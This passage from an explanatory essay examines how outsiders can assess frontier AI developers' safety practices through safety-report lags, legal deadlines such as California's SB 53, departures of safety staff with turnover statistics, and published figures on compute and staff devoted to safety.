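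But days before Doshi spoke, Google had opened the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaching its safety commitments, in an open letter published by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. They argued that a company keeps its obligations even if it calls a publicly accessible model experimental.

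*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the lawmakers wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, commit to a timetable for safety reports, and name outside testers along with the exact testing periods. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments.

The parliamentarians have the better argument about the starting date, since people who use an experimental model face the same risks as people who use a finished one. It is less clear that Google broke a promise by publishing late. Google and other developers pledged at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risks, but that phrase contains no deadline. PauseAI accuses Google of violating only the spirit of a commitment to assess risks before deployment, but of explicitly violating another commitment to explain whether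 governments and other outsiders take part in the assessment.

Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and others, but that the UK institute had received it only after the release on 25 March. The institute's findings therefore could not have influenced the decision to release. Google's April update mentioned external testers without naming them, and according to PauseAI, later reports up to June did not name them either. The public learned about the timing five months after launch, when Google answered a journalist's question.

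### The recorded lags

Each lag below is the time between the earliest well-documented public access and the first safety report. The figures for GPT-5 and for Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that researches questions on the web, come from TIME. Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI launched Grok 4 without a system card.

| Model | Public access | First safety report | Lag |
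|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | February 2025 | February or March 2025 | 22 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | None planned | No report |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | None at launch | Not established |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Same day | 0 days |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 8 July 2026 | Card dated 14 July 2026 | 6 days |
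| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 9 July 2026, general availability | Published by then | 0 days |

The six-day lag for Grok 4.5 could also be five days, depending on the launch date. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch on 8 July. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, an article on the trade site Forkast, puts the public launch on 9 July and says users of the coding tool Cursor had access a day earlier. Park found no safety documentation at launch. SpaceXAI's card may have gone online after the date it carries, so the lag may be longer.

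OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model a frontier model, since o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. That reasoning fits a pledge that Google, OpenAI and others made at the White House in 2023, which covered only models more powerful than the current state of the art. But OpenAI also promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose evaluation had found some risks below the company's threshold for withholding a model. Kahn and Nolan point out that without a report, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-4.1 crossed that threshold.

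Anthropic and Meta are missing from the table because neither Park nor Samadi gives the pairs of dates needed to calculate their lags. Park credits Anthropic with safety documentation for every model since Claude 2, and Samadi analyses Meta's report on Muse Spark, its 2026 model. Google dates Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) only "November 2025", which is too coarse for a lag in days. Google's *Gemini 3.5*, the launch announcement for Gemini 3.5 Flash, gave readers some safety information on the first day, but its paragraph on strengthened safeguards did not include test results.

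Missing reports also distort averages. The five numerical lags in the table average ten days, but this excludes Grok 4, which had no report at launch, and GPT-4.1, for which OpenAI planned none. A developer can therefore lower the industry's average by never publishing a report. Measuring the share of releases with safety results available by launch avoids this problem.

The research firm SemiAnalysis counted how often nine leading Chinese developers published safety results for their models, as reported in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Of 857 models released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, 31 (3.6%) had a published safety result for that specific model, and nine of those (1.1% of all releases) had one at or before launch. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers.

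The counting method partly explains why the share is so low. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the researchers did not apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions, and they did not count general statements that a developer had run evaluations. A company that tests one large model and releases ten smaller variants would score at most one in eleven. SemiAnalysis also warned against using these percentages to rank the companies' safety, and against treating a missing result as proof that no test was run.

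### Late reports and thin reports

Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, offered two explanations for Google's delay. The late card and its missing results suggested to him that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro before finishing its tests. Or Google might have finished the tests but adopted a policy of withholding the results until all users had the model. Outsiders would see the same three-week delay in either case.

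Ordinary causes can also delay a report. Staff have to write it, lawyers have to review it, and security specialists may want to remove details that would help an attacker. These steps can be slow even when the developer has tested thoroughly. OpenAI says it tested Deep Research rigorously before launch, and that could be true even though it published the system card 22 days later.

Bankston blamed the late and missing reports of 2025 on a "competitive rush to dominate the field". Competition may have contributed, but political pressure to publish had also weakened. Google made its 2023 pledge to the Biden administration, and by the time it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Trump administration had rescinded a Biden-era order on AI and promised lighter regulation. Even a company with no rivals might have become slower to publish once the government stopped asking. A late report shows that the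 developer was willing to launch before the public could read its results, which is some evidence of how much it valued disclosure but much weaker evidence of how it tested.

A report can be published on time and still be uninformative. Meta's card for Llama 4, from the same month as Google's, drew similar complaints about its length and detail. According to Dataconomy (2025), AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford objected to the date of Google's card and also argued that it contained too little for anyone to verify whether Google was keeping its safety commitments. The second objection would still apply if Google had published the same six pages on 25 March, with no lag.

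A safety report's length is not a good measure of its usefulness. Samadi considers Meta's report on Muse Spark the most expansive single document of those he compared, and he warns that such a comprehensive report can inspire confidence before readers understand its limits. A short report that explains which result would have stopped the launch may be more useful than a long one that doesn't.

### What to look for in a report

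Readers should check whether the developer tested the version it released. The reporting checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes this question, along with a request for a timeline from the test runs to the publication of results. SpaceXAI states that the results in its Grok 4.5 card come from the final deployed checkpoint unless it notes otherwise. By contrast, according to Samadi, OpenAI warned that the released version of o1, a reasoning model, might perform differently from the near-final version it had tested, and that its evaluations gave only a lower bound on the risk. Such a warning makes a report more credible, but readers must still judge how far the results apply to the released version.

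If a developer names its outside evaluators, journalists and researchers can check its claims by asking the evaluators what access they had and when. In April 2025, Google referred only to "third-party external testers", which left nobody to ask. It also matters which tests the outsiders ran. SpaceXAI names the companies that ran several of its coding and office benchmarks, but it names no outside evaluator in the original card's sections on cyber and biological risks.

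To tell which results could have stopped or changed the release, readers need to know the threshold, how close the model came to it, and what the developer would have done if the result had fallen on the other side. According to Samadi, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 gives much of this information. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it released the model with the stronger protections that the threshold requires.

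The Grok 4.5 card is harder to use in this way. SpaceXAI describes the model's knowledge of potentially dangerous biology and chemistry as "solid but sub-threshold". It reports scores of 65.5% on a test of practical virology and 90.9% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. The section does not give the threshold scores, so a reader can't tell how far below the threshold the model is, or what SpaceXAI would have done if it had scored higher.

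Comparing reports helps reveal missing risk areas, which are easy to overlook because readers tend to assess only the tests in front of them. Google based its Gemini 3 Pro report on its safety framework, which covers weapons, cyber attacks, the automation of AI research and harmful manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment. The topics in the Grok 4.5 card include cyber, biology, child safety, mental health and the model's honesty, but the card has no section on manipulation or loss of control. SpaceXAI does test whether the model can speed up AI research, but presents this as a useful ability rather than a risk. According to SemiAnalysis, no major Chinese developer has published dangerous-capability tests for a frontier text model that cover cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

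An omission from a safety report may be innocent. The developer may have judged a risk implausible for a weak model, or withheld the results for security reasons. A good report explains its omissions, so an unexplained one is stronger evidence of cutting corners than an explained one. Even so, it is more direct evidence that the report is incomplete than that the developer skipped tests.

### Legal deadlines

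Until 2026, a developer in the United States that published a safety report late was at most breaking a voluntary pledge. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It covers companies that train, or begin to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates' revenue (National Law Review).

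All covered developers must publish a report by launch. For smaller companies, it can be little more than a product description, with the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Only larger developers must add risk summaries. A system card can serve as the report, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*.

Under the law, a model is deployed once the developer makes it available to third parties for use, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company could argue that an "experimental" preview falls under this exception, but the claim would be hard to sustain if the preview had hundreds of millions of ordinary users. Developers have more discretion over updates, because a changed model needs a new report only if the modification is substantial, and each large developer describes in its own safety framework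 how it decides that.

Grok 4.5 came out six months after SB 53 took effect. If the model is above the law's computing threshold and SpaceXAI didn't publish the required information elsewhere, a card dated 14 July was too late. Outsiders can't establish a breach from the release date and the card's date alone. Park reports the missing card but doesn't mention SB 53.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so no release in 2026 can breach it. The version that the state legislature passed in 2025 required large developers to publish a safety protocol before deploying a frontier model. Lawmakers have since brought the text closer to California's.

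In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Code of Practice requires signatories to send the AI Office a report before launching a model, but a signatory can meet that deadline and still publish its system card weeks after launch.

These deadlines change what outsiders can infer from the lag. In the invented example used earlier for likelihood ratios, developers cut corners on 20 of 100 releases and published late for 60% of those and 30% of the others. A punctual card was mildly reassuring because only 8 of the 64 punctual releases involved corner-cutting, which lowered the probability from 20% to 12.5%.

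Suppose a legal deadline cuts the rate of late cards in both groups by nine-tenths, to 6% and 3%. The likelihood ratio for a late card is still 2, so a late card still raises the probability to about 33%. But fewer than four releases in 100 are now late, and an on-time card lowers the probability only from 20% to 19.5%. The lag then mainly measures compliance with the law, and outsiders have to look at the content of the reports for differences in testing.

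SB 53 makes the content of safety reports somewhat more trustworthy by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A large developer that fabricates a test therefore takes a legal risk as well as a reputational one. But the law requires only summaries, so a developer can comply on time and still leave out most of what readers need to judge the tests, including who the outside evaluators were and how many days they had.

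Measuring the reporting lag from release also misses models that a company uses only internally, because no system card is due while a model stays inside the company. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models and called for stronger risk-assessment requirements that cover models the major developers use internally, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

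## Departures of safety staff

Outsiders rely on people who have worked at a company for information about models it uses only internally. News reports often treat a resignation as a judgment on the employer, and they tend not to separate how many safety staff left, what those people said on leaving, and what the company did with their team.

Staff departures, public accusations and team closures can happen separately. Ten people may leave for better-paid jobs without comment, which is evidence about morale or the job market but not about any particular safety test. One person may leave and make a detailed accusation while everyone else stays. A company may also close a safety team but keep all its members. It then matters who does the team's work and whether that person can delay a launch.

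### OpenAI's losses and closed teams

Anthropic was founded by people who had left OpenAI. One of them, Ben Mann, recalled in a 2025 interview that "safety wasn't the top priority there" (*Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, transcript). He had by then helped run a competitor for four years, so he had a commercial interest in how the two companies compared.

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured up to that point, but reportedly didn't keep that promise. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in mid-May 2024. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. Leike wrote on 17 May that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team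 had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

News of the team's closure came out the same day. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research. It put another co-founder, John Schulman, in charge of alignment, the effort to make models pursue the aims their developers intend. Replying to Leike, Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

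Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI that spring, told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of the company's staff working on the long-term risks of very capable AI had also left. He estimated that the group had shrunk from about 30 people to about 16. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk, but it published no headcount to check his figures against.

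OpenAI closed another team in October 2024, when Miles Brundage, the lead author of the auditing paper discussed earlier, left as senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI. He wrote that no leading developer, including OpenAI, was ready for advanced AI, and that he wanted to publish more freely. OpenAI supported his decision and moved his staff to other teams. In February 2026 it disbanded its Mission Alignment team of six or seven people and described the change as routine reorganisation. That team had explained the company's mission to employees and the public, so its closure has little bearing on how OpenAI tests models.

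Other departures did not follow the closing of a team. Steven Adler, a safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI and called the race to advanced AI a very risky gamble. Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in distress, moved to Anthropic around the end of 2025. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He also wrote, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Doom and Gloom*, that humanity's wisdom must grow as fast as its power.

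No one can check that claim against a test or a release. Sharma had led one research team at Anthropic. Headlines called him the company's safety lead, but Anthropic told CNN that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its wider safeguards.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He complained that their safety work was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, and that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon didn't call the safety work fake.

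Coxon had little time to observe Anthropic. He told Axios that he had spent four months there and left two months before any of his shares would have vested, or become his to keep. He still owned shares in OpenAI. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) says he spent three years at Anthropic, but in the Associated Press report beneath it, the three years cover his time at both companies. According to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, a Polish report that draws on the Wall Street Journal, he had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for caution.

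His warning is harder to dismiss as self-interested because he gave up the shares. He didn't claim to have witnessed corner-cutting, and he said in the same interview that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His prediction about incentives is much like those of the formal race models, but he had felt the pressure himself.

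Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press, though Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed where the two conflict. Amodei later said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Stanciuc considers this more telling than the resignation because Hubinger is responsible for the work. But Hubinger's admission concerns an unsolved research problem, and Anthropic could have met every testing standard it set itself and still lack such a plan.

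Coxon's critics focused on his publicity. Some on the political right called him a plant meant to frighten lawmakers into regulating AI. A Washington Post article quoted in *I'm real and these are my real beliefs* (Althouse, 2026) said they made this accusation "with little evidence." On 9 September a Fox News interviewer asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties, and he answered, "Not at all." The publication Pirate Wires later reported that DEY. Ideas + Influence, a communications firm with clients in the AI safety movement, had been working with him. It cited two people with direct knowledge and an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview.

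RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), a partisan account, argues that this contradicts his answer to Fox. It does if Pirate Wires is right, though it doesn't contradict his statement to the Washington Post that he had worked with no organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it. He also acknowledged gathering about ten people in a group chat to spread the post, and has said that he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Neither he nor the firm responded to Pirate Wires.

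The dispute affects how far to trust Coxon's account of the campaign, but it has little bearing on his warning. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* notes that Pirate Wires did not challenge the warning itself. Coxon says he is not a whistleblower because he revealed no company secrets. For an outsider looking for evidence of a skipped test, the lack of such disclosures matters more than who booked his interviews.

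### What the leavers alleged

Few of the best-known statements allege a shortfall, blame competition for it and name a release that outsiders could check.

| Leaver | Shortfall alleged | Competition named | Release named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety second to products; too little computing power | No | None |
| Kokotajlo, OpenAI, June 2024 | A test without a safety board's approval | Yes | GPT-4, in Microsoft's Bing |
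| Adler, OpenAI, January 2025 | None specific to OpenAI | Yes | None |
| Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | None specific | No | None |
| Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | None witnessed at Anthropic | Yes | None |

Leike had led the team that he said was short of computing power, so he knew whether it was, but he did not attribute the shortage to competition. Adler and Coxon blamed the race between developers but did not identify any safety work that their employers had left out because of it.

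### Counting exits properly

To measure turnover, an outsider first has to decide who counts as safety staff. California's SB 53 offers a workable definition in its whistleblower provisions, which cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Leike would probably qualify, but Coxon probably wouldn't, since he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. If the departures included everyone who worries about AI, such as Coxon, the headcount would also have to include the equally worried researchers who stayed.

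Departures of safety staff are hard to track at a company that has no separate safety team. In February 2026 a former xAI employee told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" there, and Elon Musk, who runs the company, replied on X that safety was everyone's job. If so, outsiders can't distinguish safety turnover at xAI from turnover across the whole company.

The annual turnover rate is the number of exits in a year divided by average headcount. If Kokotajlo's group fell from 30 to 16 without hiring anyone, 14 people left and the average headcount was 23, so turnover was about 61%. Dividing by the original 30 instead gives 47%, which matches his estimate of "nearly half". Either figure is defensible, but using different methods for two companies would make the same turnover look different. Internal transfers need a separate count because a researcher who moves from safety to a product team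 reduces the safety staff without leaving the company.

A high departure rate among a company's safety staff points to something particular to safety work there only if it is well above the rates for both the company's other researchers and rivals' safety teams. Suppose that 30% of a company's safety staff leave in a year. If 28% of its other researchers also leave, the cause is probably something that affects the whole company, such as a leadership crisis. If only 15% of its other researchers leave but rivals' safety teams lose 29%, safety researchers are probably in demand everywhere. OpenAI and its rivals do not publish turnover by team, so outsiders have to estimate it from professional profiles and announcements, which miss people who leave quietly.

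Chance matters too, because safety teams are small. Take a team of 30 at a company where 15% of staff leave each year, and suppose that each member decides independently. The team should lose 4.5 people in an average year. The probability that it loses *k* or more is

P(*X* ≥ *k*) = Σ C(30, *i*) × 0.15^*i* × 0.85^(30−*i*), with *i* running from *k* to 30,

where C(30, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people out of 30. For ten or more exits this comes to 0.97%, or about one year in a hundred. For seven or more it comes to 15.3%, roughly one year in seven. A team can therefore lose nearly a quarter of its members in a year with nothing unusual going on.

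Journalists also notice the team with the most exits rather than picking one at random. If outsiders watch five teams of 30 people with 15% annual turnover for three years, the chance that at least one team loses seven or more people in some year is about 92%. For ten or more people, the chance is about 14%. Kokotajlo's figures are far outside this range, since a team of this kind would lose 14 or more people in only about 4 years out of 100,000.

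That last number is overstated because colleagues don't decide independently whether to leave. When a respected leader leaves, others reconsider staying, and a new employer may recruit several people from the same group. Kokotajlo described the exits at OpenAI as people individually giving up, without coordination, but people who react separately to the same event still leave around the same time.

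Suppose the 30 people form ten groups of three, and each group leaves or stays together. Average turnover is still 15%, but the chance of losing ten or more people rises from about 1% to 5%, because only four groups need to leave.

A wave of exits is also weaker evidence of discontent when people leave in groups. If discontent doubled the turnover rate to 30%, a team whose members decided independently would lose ten or more people in about 41% of years, about 43 times as often as an ordinary team. If people left in groups of three, a discontented team would lose that many in 35% of years and an ordinary team in 5%, so the ratio would drop to seven. Such a wave would still be useful evidence of discontent, but people can be discontented about many things besides skipped tests.

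### Other reasons to leave

Rivals recruit safety researchers as eagerly as other staff. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of leaving OpenAI. Schulman followed in August 2024, less than three months after taking over alignment at OpenAI, and wrote that a lack of support for that research was not why he left. Researchers also move from Anthropic to OpenAI. PC Gamer lists Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher, among the people who left Anthropic shortly before Sharma, and OpenAI had hired him to run its preparedness work. A turnover count would include his move as a loss for Anthropic, even though he stayed in the industry.

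Safety staff may also leave to start a company, even if their employer is careful. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence a month after he left OpenAI.

Money affects when staff leave, since those waiting for shares to vest, or for a chance to sell them, tend to leave soon afterwards. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares, and that sale alone would be enough to explain a cluster of departures in the following months. Outsiders can partly test for this by checking whether other departments lost people at the same time. Coxon, unusually, left just before a vesting date, so money is unlikely to have been his motive.

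People also come into conflict with their employers for reasons unrelated to competition, such as military contracts, advertising, pay or a difficult manager. Sharma's letter is so general that it could fit almost any of these.

The number of people leaving a growing safety team can be misleading, because it can rise while the turnover rate falls. For example, if a team averages 30 people and loses five in one year, its turnover rate is about 17%. If it averages 90 people two years later and loses twelve, the number of departures has more than doubled, but the turnover rate has fallen to about 13%.

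Press attention distorts the count further. Researchers had made warnings like Coxon's for years, and Gizmodo called the content of his post "not-at-all breaking news", but it eventually drew more than 170 million views. Fortune (2026) suggests that it spread so far partly because it came weeks after the public had learned of the attack on Hugging Face. A departure with the same warning in 2023 might have gone unreported, so a count based on news stories would rise as journalists became more interested, even if safety staff were leaving no more often.

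### Why silence proves little

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from ever criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused, and expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth as a result.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that the clause should not have been in its documents. Days later the company released former employees from the terms, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

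Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged in July 2024 that his company, like OpenAI, had included non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. He said Anthropic had stopped doing so and would not enforce the old terms against people who raised safety concerns. Former employees' silence before mid-2024 is therefore very weak evidence that they had nothing to report.

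California's SB 53 now forbids developers to use contracts that stop covered employees from telling the authorities about catastrophic dangers or breaches of the act. It gives no similar protection for talking to journalists, so a serious complaint may reach the state's attorney general without outsiders hearing of it.

Former employees can have reasons to stay quiet even when no contract requires it. Those who still hold stock in the company lose money if their criticism lowers its value, and those who hope to work for a rival may not want a reputation for speaking out.

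Other worried people stay because they expect to do more good inside. Hubinger evidently thinks it worthwhile to keep working at a company that he says has no plan for its central problem, and some current OpenAI employees have voiced their concerns without resigning. A company can therefore have low turnover even when its staff are very worried. Turnover may even be low because the most critical people have already left and the remaining staff are less inclined to object.

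Silence should change an outsider's mind very little, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose again that developers cut corners on 20 of 100 releases. Someone publicly criticizes 10% of those releases, and 2% of the others because of a misunderstanding or a grudge. A complaint raises the probability of corner-cutting from 20% to about 56%, while silence lowers it only to about 19%. If staff could speak freely and complained about half of the corner-cutting releases, silence would lower it to about 11%. Non-disparagement terms thus protect a company from criticism, but they also make its former employees' silence weaker evidence of care when the company has been careful.

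### Statements about a named release

This signal is strongest when several people independently describe the same safety step that a developer skipped or shortened before a particular release. Their claims have to be specific enough for someone to refute.

Kokotajlo made one such claim in June 2024, when he told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022. He said the test did not have the approval of a joint safety board that Microsoft and OpenAI had set up to review such releases. Microsoft first denied this, but after the article appeared it confirmed that the test had taken place and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand. The test therefore fell short of a stated standard, and the confirmation came from the company with the most reason to deny it. Kokotajlo also accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to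 be first, but Microsoft's confirmation covers only the missed approval. Nobody has shown that Microsoft would have waited for the board if rivals had been slower.

The Washington Post reported a similar case in July 2024. People familiar with the release of GPT-4o said that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date, and had sent invitations to the launch party before it knew the results. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible for the tests said that the team had completed them, but that doing them in a week was not the best approach.

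These accounts are more useful than general warnings because they give a specific model, test and duration, and even OpenAI's defence partly confirms them. But most of the sources were anonymous, so readers can't tell whether they had all seen the testing themselves or had heard about it from the same colleague.

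## The share of money, computing power and staff that goes to safety

Outsiders would rely less on former employees and anonymous sources if developers published how much of their money, computing power and staff they devote to safety. The safety share is the percentage of a resource that goes to safety. The money share is safety spending divided by total spending. The computing share is the chip time used for safety work divided by the developer's total chip time. The staff share is the number of safety staff divided by total headcount, counting two half-time employees as one.

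The shares of money, computing power and staff that go to safety can differ widely at the same company. Suppose a developer spends $1.5 billion a year on computing power and $500 million on 1,000 equally paid employees, and has no other costs. If 100 employees work on safety and use 2% of the computing power, safety has 10% of the staff. It costs $50 million in pay and $30 million in computing power, which is 4% of the $2 billion total.

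The money share can change while the computing and staff shares stay the same. If the developer doubles its computing budget to $3 billion and safety still gets 2% of it, the money share falls to about 3.1%, because computing now makes up more of the total. The company and its critics could then both be accurate if the company advertised the 10% staff share and the critics cited the 3% money share.

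### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The best-known public figure is the one OpenAI announced in July 2023 along with its Superalignment team. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to making AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. ("Compute" is the industry's word for computing power.)

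*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published in May 2024, days after the team's leaders resigned, reported that the team had never received anything close to 20% of OpenAI's computing power. The article relied on half a dozen anonymous sources, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and let researchers ask for extra "flex" capacity in between. The sources said that executives routinely turned down the team's flex requests, and one said that the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

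One of the sources also told Kahn that the team never learned how to calculate the 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years to July 2027, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The first reading would give the team four times as much as the second. Under the third, OpenAI could have supplied 1% in the first year and still been on course when it closed the team. Kahn's sources give good reason to think that the team got little, but outsiders can't establish from their account that OpenAI had already broken its promise.

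Two months later, five senators asked Altman in a US Senate (2024) letter whether OpenAI planned to honour the pledge. They asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could avoid giving a number by answering yes. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company would keep its promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024).

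Kwon also wrote in the letter that the pledge had always covered safety efforts throughout the company, not just one team. NDTV reported that Altman said much the same on X, promising at least 20% for safety efforts "across the entire company". The 2023 announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the computing power for superintelligence alignment, and described its work on misuse, bias and the safety of products like ChatGPT as separate and already under way. If that separate work now counts, OpenAI could meet much of the pledge with work it was already doing when it made the promise.

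People also disagreed about what the 20% was a percentage of. The original wording covers only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute", and the senators referred to 20% of OpenAI's computing resources. The South China Morning Post wrote of 20% of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could take to include later purchases.

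This matters because OpenAI has since agreed to buy far more computing power. In a letter to the company, Senator Elizabeth Warren lists commitments to buy $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft, $300 billion from Oracle, and at least 10 gigawatts of computing capacity from Nvidia. If OpenAI's capacity grew to twenty times its 2023 level (an invented figure), 20% of the 2023 amount would be 1% of the new total.

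The Superalignment team's shortage of computing power could have had causes other than competition. Five of Kahn's sources said that the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman as chief executive and staff forced the board to take Altman back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the start. Office politics could explain why the shortage got worse, and low priority could explain why it existed from the start. Outsiders would learn more if they knew which projects received the chips that the team asked for, and whether those projects were meant to respond to a rival's model.

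### The other published figures

Headcounts should be easier to publish than computing budgets. The Future of Life Institute asked the nine developers assessed in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) how many full-time technical staff worked in teams focused mainly on safety research. It asked them to count each person once, by main team, and to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research. Five of the nine returned the survey.

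Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+", for a centre that works on product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta listed teams or research topics without headcounts, and the published responses contain no figure from Google DeepMind. The researchers did not ask in the same question how many technical staff each company employed overall, so even a full set of answers would not have shown what share worked on safety.

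Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) gives the largest staffing figure. The company wrote that it had redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers had also moved to safeguards and security from pretraining and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

Anthropic says the transfer of engineers began in early April, was temporary, and had three purposes. Each team could return to its earlier work once it met set criteria, and most had met them by early summer. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes the transfer in the present tense and says the engineers are focusing "primarily on security". Someone who added 150 people to a count of Anthropic's safety staff in September would probably be including engineers who had already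 gone back to building products.

Funding figures are no easier to use. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's fund for independent research. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, pledged $1 billion in grants over a year, but WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the money will also go to health research and to easing AI's effects on jobs and mental health. OpenAI nevertheless cited the pledge in the Future of Life Institute's survey when asked whether it had a plan to keep advanced AI controllable and safe.

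| Figure | Source | What it counts | Why it isn't a safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of computing power | OpenAI | A promise based on capacity secured by July 2023 | OpenAI has not published how much it delivered |
| About 25 people | Kahn | Superalignment staff when the team closed in 2024 | Leaves out OpenAI's other safety teams |
| "10+" people | Future of Life Institute | Technical staff in Z.ai's product safety centre | No total headcount; no upper limit |
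| About 150 engineers | Anthropic | Temporary transfers from product work in 2026 | Includes reliability and privacy |
| $7.5 million | OpenAI | One grant to outside researchers | Leaves out all spending inside the company |
| $1 billion | WTOP News | A year of planned grants by the OpenAI Foundation | Covers health, jobs and other causes; not the company's budget |

All of these numbers come from the organisations themselves or from anonymous insiders, not from audited accounts. A company listed on a stock market must publish audited accounts, but outsiders could use them to calculate the share spent on safety only if the company reported safety spending separately, rather than within a single total for research and development, and explained what it included.

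Research papers are easier to count than people or chips, since anyone can sort a company's publications into safety and other work. But companies decide what to publish, so competition could raise the safety share of their papers without any increase in safety work. This would happen if a developer stopped publishing its best methods to keep rivals from copying them but continued to publish its safety research.

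### When effort grows and the share falls

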